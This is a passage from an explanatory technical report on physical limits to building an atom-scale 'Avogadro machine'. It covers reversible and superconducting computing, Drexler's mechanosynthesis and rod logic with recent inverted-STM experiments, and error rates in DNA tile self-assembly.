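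No known law forbids such a switch. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, notes that the heat from a reversible gate has no fundamental lower limit. But a fast switch needs strong forces between its parts, and in a solid those forces also tend to make the surrounding atoms vibrate, which is heat. The molecular transistor could not follow a femtosecond voltage ramp because its RC time constant is a hundred times too long. Machines with moving parts, such as Drexler's proposed rod logic, face a similar trade-off because friction increases with speed.

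Correcting errors would add heat because it requires erasing information. In an Avogadro machine running at full speed, these erasures alone would give off more than a kilowatt if more than about one step in 3 x 10^15 went wrong. Nielsen objected in 1998 that reversible designs have higher error rates, and correcting those extra errors would add to the heat.

### Reversible chips in silicon

Engineers have been building adiabatic chips since the 1990s. DeBenedictis counts about a dozen research programmes that made test chips, many of which worked as expected, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) calculated that adiabatic circuits could reduce switching energy about tenfold, but Vaire's first chip has achieved a much smaller reduction.

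That chip, called Ice River, is made with an ordinary 22-nanometre manufacturing process and runs at 500 megahertz. Its power supply is a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum. Michael Frank, a scientist at Vaire who has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, says in *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* (Science News) that no earlier chip had combined reversible logic with a resonant power supply on the chip itself.

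Vaire reports its results as recovery factors. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines the factor as the energy the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy that becomes heat. An ordinary chip loses all of the energy, so its factor is 1. The fraction recovered is

1 - 1/(recovery factor)

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors on the chip and 1.41 for an adder circuit. The array therefore recovered about 44 per cent of its energy and the adder about 29 per cent. The article's claim that the array reclaims 1.77 times the energy an ordinary circuit would waste cannot be right, because a circuit cannot recover more energy than would have been wasted.

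The adder result matters more because an adder performs logic, while the capacitors only store and release charge. It also agrees with the Science News report that the chip used about 30 per cent less energy in an August 2025 test than a regular chip doing the same computation. Vaire's simulations had predicted 50 per cent. In *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, Earley told Clarke that the company had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple, and that a second chip would concentrate on the logic.

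Simulations by Łukowski and colleagues suggest that better circuits could save more energy. They designed adiabatic gates for a newer 16-nanometre process and used them to design a small multiplier and a circuit that compares two four-bit numbers. At reduced speeds and higher voltages, the gates used as little as about a fifth of the energy of ordinary ones. But the simulations also showed fixed losses. For example, the transistor that returns charge to the supply switches off before the capacitor is empty, and the remaining charge is lost. More complicated gates trap extra charge between their transistors, so a whole processor may not achieve the savings seen in simple circuits.

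The power supply may be the greater obstacle. A reversible chip draws about as much power from its supply as an ordinary chip does, but returns most of it. The supply therefore has to store and release nearly all of that energy in every cycle, usually using an inductor, a coil that stores energy in a magnetic field. DeBenedictis argues that losses in these coils have prevented earlier designs from being scaled up.

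He proposes using kinetic inductors, strips of superconducting film that store energy mainly in the motion of their charge carriers. They can sit closer together than ordinary coils because they don't rely on magnetic fields. He calculates that a reversible version of an ordinary 14-watt chip could occupy about one square centimetre and run at one gigahertz at very low temperature. A leading AI chip would need hundreds of layers of the film. The most practical first use may be in control circuits for quantum computers, some of which already operate at about 4 kelvin. He has supported the proposal with calculations and simulations but has not built a chip to test it.

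### Circuits near absolute zero

Superconductors carry a steady current without resistance, which removes a major source of heat. In December 2025, a team led by MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported moving bits while releasing less heat per step than the Landauer limit.

Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025), in *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, describe a ring of 256 Josephson junctions, which are weak links between superconductors. Each bit is a vortex, a tiny loop of current that carries the smallest possible unit of magnetic flux, Φ₀. A small current pushes the vortices around the ring, from one junction to the next. If the total current is I, moving one vortex past one of the 256 junctions releases

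E = IΦ₀ / 256

At 4.2 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 4 × 10^-23 joules. The heat per step was below this limit when a vortex took longer than about 0.7 nanoseconds to go round the ring, but only if the ring held at least ten vortices. The team thinks the vortices repel one another, which helps them past small irregularities in the ring.

The result is consistent with Landauer's principle, because the ring moves bits without erasing them. The ring performs no logic, but Tolpygo and colleagues consider it a necessary first step, since any reversible computer has to move data.

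Their second ring included nSQUIDs, components that could perform reversible logic. Each is a small superconducting loop with two junctions. A control signal can gradually switch it between having one stable state and having two, which represent 0 and 1. The second ring released at least 16 times the Landauer limit per step. Vortices seem to travel faster through the ordinary sections than through the nSQUIDs, so they repeatedly speed up and slow down, losing energy each time. The team also suspects that some energy reflects back where the sections meet, and that stray magnetic flux trapped during cooling interferes. They had not yet used the nSQUIDs for logic.

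Another superconducting device, the adiabatic quantum flux parametron, has performed logic operations. Its current can flow in either of two directions, which represent 0 and 1, and a clock signal gradually creates and removes the barrier between these two states. In 2020, Christopher Ayala and colleagues described MANA, a microprocessor made from these devices. They reported that each device used 1.4 x 10^-21 joule per operation, about 35 times the Landauer limit at 4.2 kelvin.

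Herr, an engineer at the research institute imec, has modelled a way to reduce this further. A common gate in this technology outputs the majority value of its three inputs. The gate pushes any input that differs from the majority into an unstable state, and that input loses a lot of energy when it resets. Herr's design adds a copy of each input, which keeps the original stable, then erases the copy with a "terminate" gate that releases only kT ln 2. With realistic manufacturing variations, he calculates that a chip with a billion devices would release about seven times the limit. But it would do about a thousandth as much computation per unit of area as conventional superconducting logic. He suggests using it to control and read quantum bits rather than as a general high-speed processor.

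*Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) proposes storing ordinary bits in the spin, or magnetic direction, of single charge carriers in germanium. The basic gate is equivalent to a Toffoli gate, which reversibly flips one bit only when two others have the right values. Voltage pulses move the middle of three carriers back and forth between two sites where its spin turns about different axes. The two neighbours affect how fast the spin turns, so the pulses flip it only for one combination of the neighbours' values.

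In Loss's simulations, the gate takes 172 nanoseconds and gives the wrong result up to 0.53 per cent of the time. At 4 kelvin, it would release about 125 times as much heat as the Landauer limit. He calculates that smaller electrodes, better materials and lower voltages could bring the heat below the limit, but nobody has built the gate in this form. The error rate is high for a computer, and one correction scheme he considers would multiply the hardware and energy by 81.

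All these cold devices need refrigeration. Loss assumes that removing one joule of heat at 4 kelvin takes about 300 joules of electricity. A step that releases exactly the Landauer limit at 4 kelvin would therefore use more than four times the room-temperature limit in electricity.

| Device | Stage | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice River capacitor array | measured | stores and returns charge | 44% of energy recovered |
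| Ice River adder | measured | logic | 29% of energy recovered |
| 16-nanometre adiabatic gates | simulated | logic | up to about 5 times less energy than ordinary gates |
| kinetic-inductor supply | designed | powers reversible logic | could suit a 14-watt chip |
| ring of 256 junctions | measured | moves data | below the Landauer limit at 4.2 K |
| ring with nSQUIDs | measured | moves data | 16 times the limit |
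| MANA microprocessor | built | logic | about 35 times the limit per device |
| parametrons with terminate gates | modelled | logic | about 7 times the limit |
| germanium spin gate | simulated | logic | about 125 times the limit at 4 K |
| molecular transistor | designed | logic | 1/3,000 of the room-temperature limit, if slowed |

### The case for and against reversible chips

Supporters of reversible computing argue that ordinary chips will soon run out of ways to save energy. If designers keep lowering the energy of each switch, thermal noise will eventually cause too many errors. A reversible chip can keep its signals strong because it recovers most of their energy. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories, where Frank used to work, conclude that reversible computing "will soon be the only remaining way forward" for general digital computing. Vaire says its team believes that all computation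 will be reversible within 15 years.

According to FirstPrinciples, theoretical estimates suggest that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times more efficient than ordinary ones. To reach that efficiency, a chip otherwise identical to an ordinary one would have to recover 99.975 per cent of its energy, compared with the Ice River adder's 29 per cent. FirstPrinciples also reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. In November 2026, Vaire's website listed no results from a second chip.

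Outside engineers' doubts are mostly about the timetable and the cost rather than the physics. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, calls Ice River "quite exciting" in Science News but expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. Packing more chips together can make up for their lower speed, but it raises the price. Thornton thinks adiabatic circuits are unlikely to replace general-purpose processors and recommends them for repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy. DeBenedictis says Vaire is closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. But he describes the field as a possible "infinite loop", in which each new group wins funding, builds a working test chip and then fails to scale it up.

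Even the plans of reversible computing's supporters depend on running far more slowly than de Garis's Avogadro machine. Vaire hopes to reach one billion cycles a second, and Merkle and colleagues would run their sugar-cube-sized computer at ten million. Each atom in de Garis's machine would switch a million times faster than Vaire's target.

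## Building machines atom by atom

An Avogadro machine would need about 10^24 atoms in chosen places, and no existing factory can individually position anywhere near that many. Drexler proposes atomically precise manufacturing, in which vast numbers of molecular machines would build objects by pressing reactive molecules together at chosen points. A Canadian company has carried out a few of the chemical steps this would require, one at a time, on very cold silicon.

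### Drexler's factory

Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid, where they collide at random. If a molecule has ten identical sites, the chemist can't choose which one reacts. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which stiff molecular machines control where molecules meet. A machine would carry a reactive group of atoms to one site and press it into place until a bond formed. It would work in a vacuum, so that no stray molecule could react there first.

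In the factory he describes, sorting devices pick out the right raw molecules and load them onto moving belts. Rollers press the molecules onto growing parts, and small robotic arms build the more irregular parts. Larger machines then join the parts into blocks, and the blocks into finished objects. De Garis's molecular robots with conveyor belts would work in much the same way.

The machines have to be stiff because heat makes them shake. If the tip of an arm behaves like a spring of stiffness K, its typical error in position is

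σ = √(kT/K)

With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature. If the tip has to hit one atom in a row spaced 0.25 nanometres apart, it will drift closer to a neighbouring atom about once in a billion operations. With half the stiffness, this happens about once in 70,000. Drexler therefore based many of his designs on diamond and similar materials, which are among the stiffest known.

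Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, lists the book's performance targets in a review of the field. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and a factory would build a one-kilogram object in under 10^4 seconds, or less than three hours. Production systems could double in number in the same time. A small arm would not have to move fast to perform a million operations a second, because it has little distance to cover. A tip that travels 100 nanometres to its target and back a million times a second moves at an average of 0.2 metres a second, slower than walking pace.

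### Computing with sliding rods

Drexler also designed a mechanical computer that such a factory could build. The design, called rod logic, uses rods about a nanometre wide that slide lengthwise through channels in a solid block (Freitas, *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, 1999). Each rod carries knobs, and where two rods cross, a knob on one can block a knob on the other.

The simplest gate is a NOT gate, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. It works in four steps:

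1. The input rod slides to one of two positions, which represent 0 and 1. In the 1 position, its knob sits in the path of the output rod's knob.
2. A drive mechanism pulls on the output rod through a spring.
3. If the input is 0, the path is clear and the output rod slides forward, which counts as a 1. If the input is 1, the knobs meet, the output rod stays where it is, and the spring stretches.
4. After other rods have used the result, the drive mechanism relaxes the spring and the rods return to their starting positions.

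Hackaday's *Rod Logic and Graphene* (2015) compares this cycle of pulling and resetting to the clock in an electronic chip. With a second input rod, the output rod can move only if both inputs are 0. This makes a NOR gate, so rods alone are enough to build any logic circuit.

Freitas gives the size of a gate as about 16 cubic nanometres. About 2,800 atoms of solid diamond would fill that volume. A gate would switch in 0.1 nanoseconds. Drexler's example of a complete processor has a million gates and 10,000 registers, the cells that store bits, in a cube 400 nanometres wide. It would perform about a billion operations a second and use 60 nanowatts.

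Each gate would release about 1.3 x 10^-23 joule of heat per cycle, about 220 times less than the Landauer limit at room temperature. The gates can go below the limit because their rods retrace their movements and erase no information. The registers, however, erase information when they reset. Each stores its bit in the position of a small ball and resets to 0 by pushing the ball to one end, much as the piston pushes the gas molecule in the box. If every register reset once per cycle, the registers would together release at least 29 nanowatts and the gates only 13, although there are a hundred times as many gates.

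A cubic centimetre packed with these processors would give off about a million watts. Drexler's target for cooling that volume is a tenth as much, even with coolant flowing through branching pipes at nearly the speed of sound. Most of the processors would therefore have to be idle or run slowly.

Rod logic is also far too slow for de Garis's femtosecond switching. A push travels along a diamond rod at about the speed of sound in diamond, 10^4 metres a second. Freitas estimates that mechanical computers could not switch faster than about once every 50 picoseconds, 50,000 times slower than de Garis's switches. Freitas thinks their advantage is that engineers can understand and model them more easily than molecular electronics.

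Critics have also suggested that parts this small would stick together, because they have so much surface for their volume. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* replies that designers have studied the problem since 1959, when Feynman suggested running tiny bearings without oil. Drexler analysed it in 1987 and found that if the atomic bumps on a shaft and its sleeve do not line up, the forces nearly cancel, because some atoms are climbing over bumps while others are sliding down.

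*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) describes a design that avoids most sliding contact by using only stiff bars and the hinges that connect them. Four bars joined in a parallelogram represent 1 when they lean to the right and 0 when they stand upright. A "lock" is two such parallelograms joined by a connecting bar. When one parallelogram leans, the connecting bar tilts out of line with the sides of the other and jams it, so either parallelogram can be at 1, but not both at once.

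The second component, a "balance", is a bar hinged at its middle and both ends, with each end connected to a lock. The inputs jam one of the locks. When the clock pushes the middle of the bar, the jammed end stays still and the free end moves, which gives the output. Merkle and colleagues show how to combine locks and balances into every standard logic gate, a memory and a reversible Fredkin gate. Their simulations suggest that molecular versions would use far less energy than electronic computers, but the team had not built a working system of any size.

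Experimenters have made a few devices related to rod logic. In 1996, researchers at IBM in Zurich used an STM to slide ball-shaped carbon molecules along steps on a copper surface, like beads on an abacus. The same year, another group made a mechanical latch about 50 nanometres across and moved it back and forth with a fine probe. Freitas notes that it resembles one of Drexler's gates. But nobody has made a molecular rod-logic gate, so rod logic remains at the lowest grade of feasibility.

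### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known criticism of Drexler's proposal came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering ball-shaped carbon molecules. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) recounts the dispute, which began with Smalley's September 2001 article in *Scientific American*.

Smalley made two objections to building machines atom by atom. He called the first "fat fingers". A chemical reaction involves the atoms around the reacting site as well as the one that moves, perhaps ten in all, and he argued that a machine would need about ten manipulators to control them. The manipulators would themselves be made of atoms, so they could not all fit around the site. His second objection, "sticky fingers", was that an atom bonded firmly enough for a manipulator to carry it might not detach at its destination.

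Drexler replied that his machines had no fingers. A single tool would hold a reactive group by an ordinary chemical bond, and the other atoms near the site would stay in place because they were bonded to their neighbours. Whether the tool released the group would depend on the strengths of the competing bonds, which a designer could choose. Enzymes already guide reactions without gripping every atom. The physicist Mark Gubrud, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describes an assembler as a "flexible, programmable catalyst".

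Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes in his 2003 debate with Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News*. He pointed out that enzymes work in water, and that living things do not use them to make silicon crystals or metals such as steel. If Drexler's machines worked without water, Smalley argued, Drexler would have to say what chemistry they used. Drexler answered that machines could position molecules in a vacuum, and that engineers should study complete systems of such machines.

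Drexler and Smalley were partly arguing about different machines. Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) had described tiny assemblers that could build almost anything physical law allows. *Nanosystems* describes factories that make a limited range of stiff materials, and according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the term "universal assembler" does not appear in it. Smalley was nevertheless right that every tool must react only at the intended site and release what it is supposed to deliver. Drexler's calculations suggested this was possible, but nobody had demonstrated it with the tools he proposed.

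### Reviews by outside experts

A committee of the US National Academies examined Drexler's proposal in 2006, at Congress's request. It identified no specific technical flaw in his calculations, according to Open Philanthropy. But the committee concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of the proposed factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments to test the idea.

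Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive in a report two years earlier, saying it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy gives that report less weight because its discussion of the subject is only two pages long and seems to refer to the assemblers in *Engines of Creation*.

Open Philanthropy reviewed atomically precise manufacturing and found no scientific consensus on whether it is feasible even in principle. The five specialists it interviewed, including Drexler, generally thought some form of it was plausible. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who has worked on moving single atoms, expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. Drexler and another supporter, Chris Phoenix, thought that a powerful version might be built in less than a decade with a lot of money and agreement on how to proceed. The other three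 expected it to take longer. More than a decade later nobody has built one, but Drexler and Phoenix's estimate assumed a large, coordinated programme that nobody has set up.

Rintamaki's more technical review is sympathetic to Drexler. He finds that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, though the machines may not reach the speeds and strengths in the book, and that researchers had published only a handful of relevant experiments. He divides the remaining work into five milestones: any mechanosynthesis at all, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see.

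The early experiments he lists belong to the first milestone. In 1990, IBM researchers reported spelling their company's name with 35 xenon atoms, but xenon barely sticks to the surface, so this formed no strong bonds. In 2003, a Japanese group removed single silicon atoms from a crystal at 78 kelvin and put atoms back, using only the mechanical pressure of a probe. Silicon atoms form strong bonds, so the probe had both picked up and released firmly bonded atoms. But as with most such probes, the exact arrangement of atoms at its tip was hard to control, which makes a reaction difficult to repeat or redesign.

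### Turning the microscope upside down

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, found a way to control both sides of the reaction. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company fund the company's work.

The company's STM scans a broad, flat-ended probe over a surface dotted with tall, sharp molecules, rather than a sharp tip over a flat surface. The probe is a silicon pyramid that the team heats to 1,200 °C, which leaves a clean crystal terrace tens of nanometres wide at its top. The team builds on this terrace. As the probe passes over a molecule, electrons tunnel between them, and the molecule acts as the sharp tip and images the probe.

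The tools are molecules, each with a rigid cage of carbon atoms and one germanium atom, three legs that bond to the surface, and a head of two carbon atoms. An iodine atom caps the head and keeps it from reacting too early. The molecules all have the same known structure, unlike the tips of ordinary STMs.

In December 2025, Barrera and colleagues reported using these tools to remove single hydrogen atoms from the probe. They covered the silicon with hydrogen, took an image through one molecule, and then used a higher voltage to knock off the molecule's iodine cap. They lined up the exposed carbon with the chosen hydrogen atom and set the voltage to zero so that no current could drive the reaction. They then moved the two surfaces together by 0.2 nanometres, pulled back and took another image to check for changes. They repeated this, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time, until the hydrogen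 moved to the tool. In the example they show, this happened at 0.35 nanometres.

According to their calculations, the hydrogen atom's energy is about 2 eV lower on the carbon than on the silicon, but when the surfaces are apart, a barrier of about 1.2 eV keeps the atom from crossing. At 4.4 kelvin, the temperature they worked at, it would practically never get over that barrier. Pressing works because moving the surfaces closer shrinks the barrier until it vanishes.

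The tool removed exactly one hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials, but only 20 of those atoms were the ones the team had aimed at. In the remaining trial, the tool appears to have broken, and the probe pressed too hard and a large patch of hydrogen was lost. When the team then tried to remove a second atom beside the first, they removed a single atom in all 24 attempts and the right one in 21.

This result supports Drexler on fat fingers. One tool was enough because the crystal held the surrounding silicon atoms in place. The tool sometimes missed, so aiming was still a problem, though the team corrected some misses by moving the gap to the next site. The experiment provides little evidence about sticky fingers, because the tool only had to take an atom and keep it.

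### Adding carbon and removing silicon

A tool for building must release the parts it places. In May 2026, the company reported using the same type of molecule to attach the molecule's two-carbon head to the probe. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) first removed two neighbouring hydrogen atoms, which left two silicon atoms ready to bond. They then pressed the uncapped head against this site. In their simulations, a carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms, and as the surfaces move apart, the bond between the head and the tool's germanium atom breaks. The two-carbon unit then tips over and bonds to the other silicon atom, forming a small bridge.

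The team placed these units in patterns, including an X of nine units (18 carbon atoms). They also pressed a fresh tool against a unit already in place, joining the tool's own unit to it to form a four-carbon chain. To test how well the steps work in sequence, they built two of these chains side by side.

| Step | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| place a two-carbon unit | 184 of 197 | 93% |
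| place a second unit beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| extend one unit to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| extend the other unit to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the steps fail independently, about 70 per cent of attempts to build the eight-atom pattern should succeed. In the most common identified error, the tool took a nearby hydrogen atom instead of delivering its carbon. The finished structures lasted for days or weeks at 4 kelvin. The team identified them by comparing STM images with simulated ones and by ruling out other arrangements, so the evidence for the exact bonds is good but indirect.

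These results support Drexler on sticky fingers, since a tool carried a fragment by a strong bond and released it in the right place more than nine times in ten. However, the company's next paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026), showed that Smalley's worry was real. It reported using the same tool on bare silicon, without the hydrogen that had covered everything except the target. The tool delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 per cent. In many of the others, the carbon stayed on the tool and pulled a silicon atom out of the crystal.

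Bond strengths help to explain this. The team calculated that breaking the bond between the tool's germanium and its carbon head takes 5.21 eV, and breaking the new bond between the carbon and the silicon takes 5.18 eV. The silicon atom's three bonds to the crystal are much weaker, at roughly 2.2 to 2.6 eV each, and can break one after another. Small differences in position can therefore determine which bonds break.

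Blue and colleagues used the stickiness to pull silicon atoms out of the surface. They shortened the tool's legs and replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which raised the strength of the bond to the head to 5.49 eV. The new tool never released its head. It pulled out a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. They used it to remove about ten silicon atoms in sequence, leaving an L-shaped gap. When one operation left a loose silicon atom on the surface, they removed that too.

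The redesign is strong evidence for Drexler's claim that designers can choose what a tool does. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a cryonics publication whose writers hope for molecular repair of frozen patients, concludes that fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions" in these systems. That is a fair reading, but the tools have moved only hydrogen, carbon and silicon, on one kind of crystal. Smalley's question of how much chemistry can work without water remains mostly open.

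Merkle and Freitas co-authored all three papers. They have worked on the theory of these tools since the early 2000s and are among the idea's main supporters. The company has applied for patents and keeps the data behind the silicon-removal paper private, though it will consider requests from academics.

The working conditions are also far from those of a factory. Barrera and colleagues kept the pressure in their vacuum chamber below 3 x 10^-10 millibar, less than a trillionth of atmospheric pressure. Each molecular tool works only once. The tools land on the surface at random, so the experimenters must search for one that is standing upright. Neither Barrera and colleagues nor Cowie and colleagues say how long an operation takes, but it involves several images and repeated approaches, so one operation a minute is probably a generous estimate.

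### Forty thousand atoms inside a crystal

A team led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has moved atoms much faster, though not to build anything new. In 2026, Julian Klein and colleagues used an electron beam to shift chromium atoms inside a magnetic crystal of chromium, sulphur and bromine (summarised by the physics software project Questaal, 2026). Each chromium atom moves from its normal position into a gap between other atoms, leaving an empty site behind. This defect can change the crystal's magnetic and optical properties.

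The team created more than 40,000 of these defects in under 40 minutes, or about 17 a second, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Researchers Move 10,000 Atoms in Minutes at Room Temperature*. The crystal was 13 nanometres thick, and the beam pushed whole columns of atoms at once. In MIT's *Researchers “reprogram” materials by quickly rearranging their atoms*, team member Frances Ross compares the method to a photocopier. Unlike the Ottawa experiments, this method works at room temperature.

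The result has little bearing on the dispute between Drexler and Smalley, because the beam uses no molecular tool and adds no atoms. It moves chromium within an existing crystal, and can do so only because the crystal has suitable gaps. The method might be used to write patterns, perhaps including data, into a material, but it could not assemble a rod-logic gate from separate atoms.

### From a few atoms to a kilogram

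A kilogram of carbon contains

1,000 g ÷ 12 g x 6.02 x 10^23 = 5 x 10^25 atoms

There are about 526,000 minutes in a year, so one machine that placed an atom a minute would need about 10^20 years to build a kilogram. That is about seven billion times the age of the universe. Drexler's devices would each perform 10^6 operations a second for 10^4 seconds, or 10^10 operations in all. If each operation adds one atom, the factory needs

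5 x 10^25 ÷ 10^10 = 5 x 10^15 devices

working at the same time.

| Method | Atoms a second | Time for one kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| one STM, at one atom a minute | 0.017 | 10^20 years |
| a beam as fast as MIT's, if it could build | 17 | 10^17 years |
| one of Drexler's devices | 10^6 | 1.6 x 10^12 years |
| 5 x 10^15 of Drexler's devices | 5 x 10^21 | under three hours |

Drexler and Smalley agreed that a single machine assembling material atom by atom would be too slow to make useful amounts. Smalley calculated in 2001 that even a machine placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to assemble a few grams or tens of grams of material. A useful factory therefore needs enormous numbers of machines, which in practice means machines that build more machines.

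The devices would need little material. Rintamaki gives the size of Drexler's robotic arm as about four million atoms. If made entirely of carbon, 5 x 10^15 arms would have a mass of 0.4 grams. If the factory could copy itself, their number could grow from one to 5 x 10^15 in about 52 doublings, which would take about six days at Drexler's 10^4 seconds per doubling.

Making the first one is harder. Building a single arm at one atom a minute would take nearly eight years, even if every operation succeeded. The arm would also need a supply of fresh tools, a source of power and a way to receive instructions, and the factory could not copy anything until all of these were working together inside it.

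Errors are another obstacle. At the 93 per cent success rate for placing a two-carbon unit, the chance of 100 successes in a row is less than one in a thousand. An arm of four million atoms would need about two million such steps. The silicon-removal tool succeeded 163 times without a failure, but its true failure rate could still be nearly 2 per cent. A builder could check each step and repair mistakes, as the Ottawa team did with the loose silicon atom, but checking takes time and some mistakes may be impossible to undo.

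Automation should help, because software can work day and night and choose its next step faster than a person. In September 2026, Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules to build materials, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). But a large microscope would still move more slowly than a molecular arm, and even a million STMs, each placing one atom per second, would need more than a trillion years to build a kilogram of material.

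Laboratory experiments have thus demonstrated mechanosynthesis as a kind of chemistry, but not atomically precise manufacturing. The Ottawa experiments clearly pass Rintamaki's first milestone and begin the second, with carbon chains four atoms long and gaps about ten atoms in size. No one has used mechanosynthesis to make a moving part.

Drexler favours starting with proteins, DNA and other molecules that assemble themselves in water, rather than with scanning microscopes. Engineers would use these molecules to build the first, simpler machines, then use those to build stiffer ones, until they could work with diamond in a vacuum. Richard Jones, a physicist whom Open Philanthropy interviewed, agrees that soft molecules are a more promising start, but doubts that they can lead to hard machines such as those made of diamond.

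## Computers that assemble themselves

In self-assembly, loose parts drift through a liquid, collide at random and stick where they fit. No tool has to place each part, so billions of copies of an object can form at once in a test tube. De Garis expected advanced artilects, including one the size of an asteroid, to build themselves this way. Chemists have used self-assembly to make DNA structures of up to about 200 million atoms, and some smaller DNA structures carry out simple calculations as they grow.

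### De Garis's "embryofacture"

An embryo starts as one cell. As the cells divide, chemical signals from their neighbours switch genes on and off, so cells in different places make different proteins and become different tissues. De Garis wants engineers to manufacture products in a similar way, which he calls "embryofacture", short for embryological manufacture. He thinks the growth instructions would be too complicated for people to write, because nobody could predict what a given set of instructions would produce. He proposes breeding them instead:

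1. Engineers make a huge number of random strings of artificial DNA.
2. Each string directs the growth of a small blob of molecules.
3. Molecular robots measure how close each blob comes to the desired shape or function.
4. The engineers copy the strings that produced the best blobs, with small random changes, and discard the rest.
5. They repeat the cycle until the blobs work well.

The finished parts would then have to assemble themselves into a larger machine, although engineers would build the first, primitive artilects piece by piece. Later artilects might evolve new parts inside their own bodies at electronic speeds, and people would have to give up on fully understanding them.

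The plan combines three claims that need separate evidence: parts can assemble themselves, growth can follow a program, and evolution can find that program. It also needs molecular robots to measure the blobs, even though de Garis turned to embryofacture partly because he doubted that building with such robots was practical.

His example of self-assembly, the virus, is a good one. In 1955, Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat and Robley Williams separated the tobacco mosaic virus into its protein and genetic material. When they mixed the two back together, infectious viruses formed in the test tube.

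### Why the bonds must be weak

DNA is convenient for studying self-assembly because chemists can choose which pieces bind to each other. A DNA strand is a chain of four kinds of units, called bases, and two strands bind where their bases match. Nadrian Seeman proposed DNA as a building material in 1982, according to *Building big with DNA gets a software upgrade* (Boettner, 2026). One building block is the DNA tile, a small piece of DNA with four "sticky ends" that bind to matching ends on other tiles. Each sticky end is typically 5 to 10 bases long.

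If these bonds were permanent, every wrong tile that touched a growing structure would stay there, but if they were too weak, the structure would dissolve. Designers therefore choose a temperature and tile concentration at which one bond is too weak to hold a tile but two are just strong enough. A tile then usually stays only if it matches both of its neighbours.

This rule also lets a growing structure compute. The two neighbours act as inputs, and only a tile that matches both can stay. Its other two sticky ends are the outputs, which determine what can attach next. With the right set of tiles, this process can in principle carry out any computation.

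### How speed causes errors

Winfree (1998), in *Simulations of Computing by Self-Assembly*, modelled how often such growth goes wrong. In his model, tiles arrive at the same rate whether they fit or not, but tiles with more correct bonds stay longer. If G is the strength of one bond in units of kT, a tile with b correct bonds leaves at a rate proportional to

e^(-bG)

For slow, accurate growth, tiles should arrive only slightly faster than tiles with two correct bonds leave, so the arrival rate is roughly proportional to e^(-2G). A wrong tile with one correct bond usually leaves quickly, at a rate proportional to e^(-G). But if another tile arrives first and binds to it, the mistake is locked in. The chance of this is roughly the arrival rate divided by the leaving rate:

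e^(-2G) ÷ e^(-G) = e^(-G)

Stronger bonds therefore reduce errors, but the tiles must then be scarcer in the liquid, so growth slows down. The error rate is proportional to e^(-G) and the speed to e^(-2G), so the speed is proportional to the square of the error rate, and reducing errors by a factor of ten makes growth a hundred times slower.

In *Physical principles for DNA tile self-assembly*, Evans and Winfree (2017) calculate that the time to grow a flawless square increases with the fifth power of its width. A square ten times as wide has a hundred times as many tiles, so the error rate per tile must be a hundred times lower, which makes growth 10,000 times slower. The square also has ten times as many layers, so it takes 100,000 times as long to grow.

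If each tile has a probability p of being wrong, a structure of n tiles has a probability (1 - p)^n of being flawless. An early experiment that Evans and Winfree discuss had an error rate of about 1.4 per cent per tile, and a later one reached 0.03 per cent.

| Tiles in the structure | Chance of no errors at 1.4% | Chance of no errors at 0.03% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 97% |
| 1,000 | less than one in a million | 74% |
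| 10,000 | practically zero | 5% |

A structure of 10^24 parts would need an error rate of about 10^-24 per part to have a reasonable chance of being flawless. Reducing the error rate from 0.03 per cent to that level by slowing growth alone would require slowing it by a factor of about 10^41.

A machine can be useful despite some defects. A memory, for example, can skip its bad bits. But when each new tile depends on earlier ones, one wrong tile can change the pattern of everything that grows after it.

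### Proofreading

*Proofreading tile sets* (Winfree and Bekbolatov, 2004) describes a way to reduce errors that slows assembly much less. Each tile is replaced with a block of tiles, such as two by two, whose inner sticky ends match only within that block. If the first tile in a block is wrong, the block can be completed only by adding a second tile that also mismatches its neighbour outside the block. Adding a second mismatched tile takes time, so the first will probably fall off before it happens.

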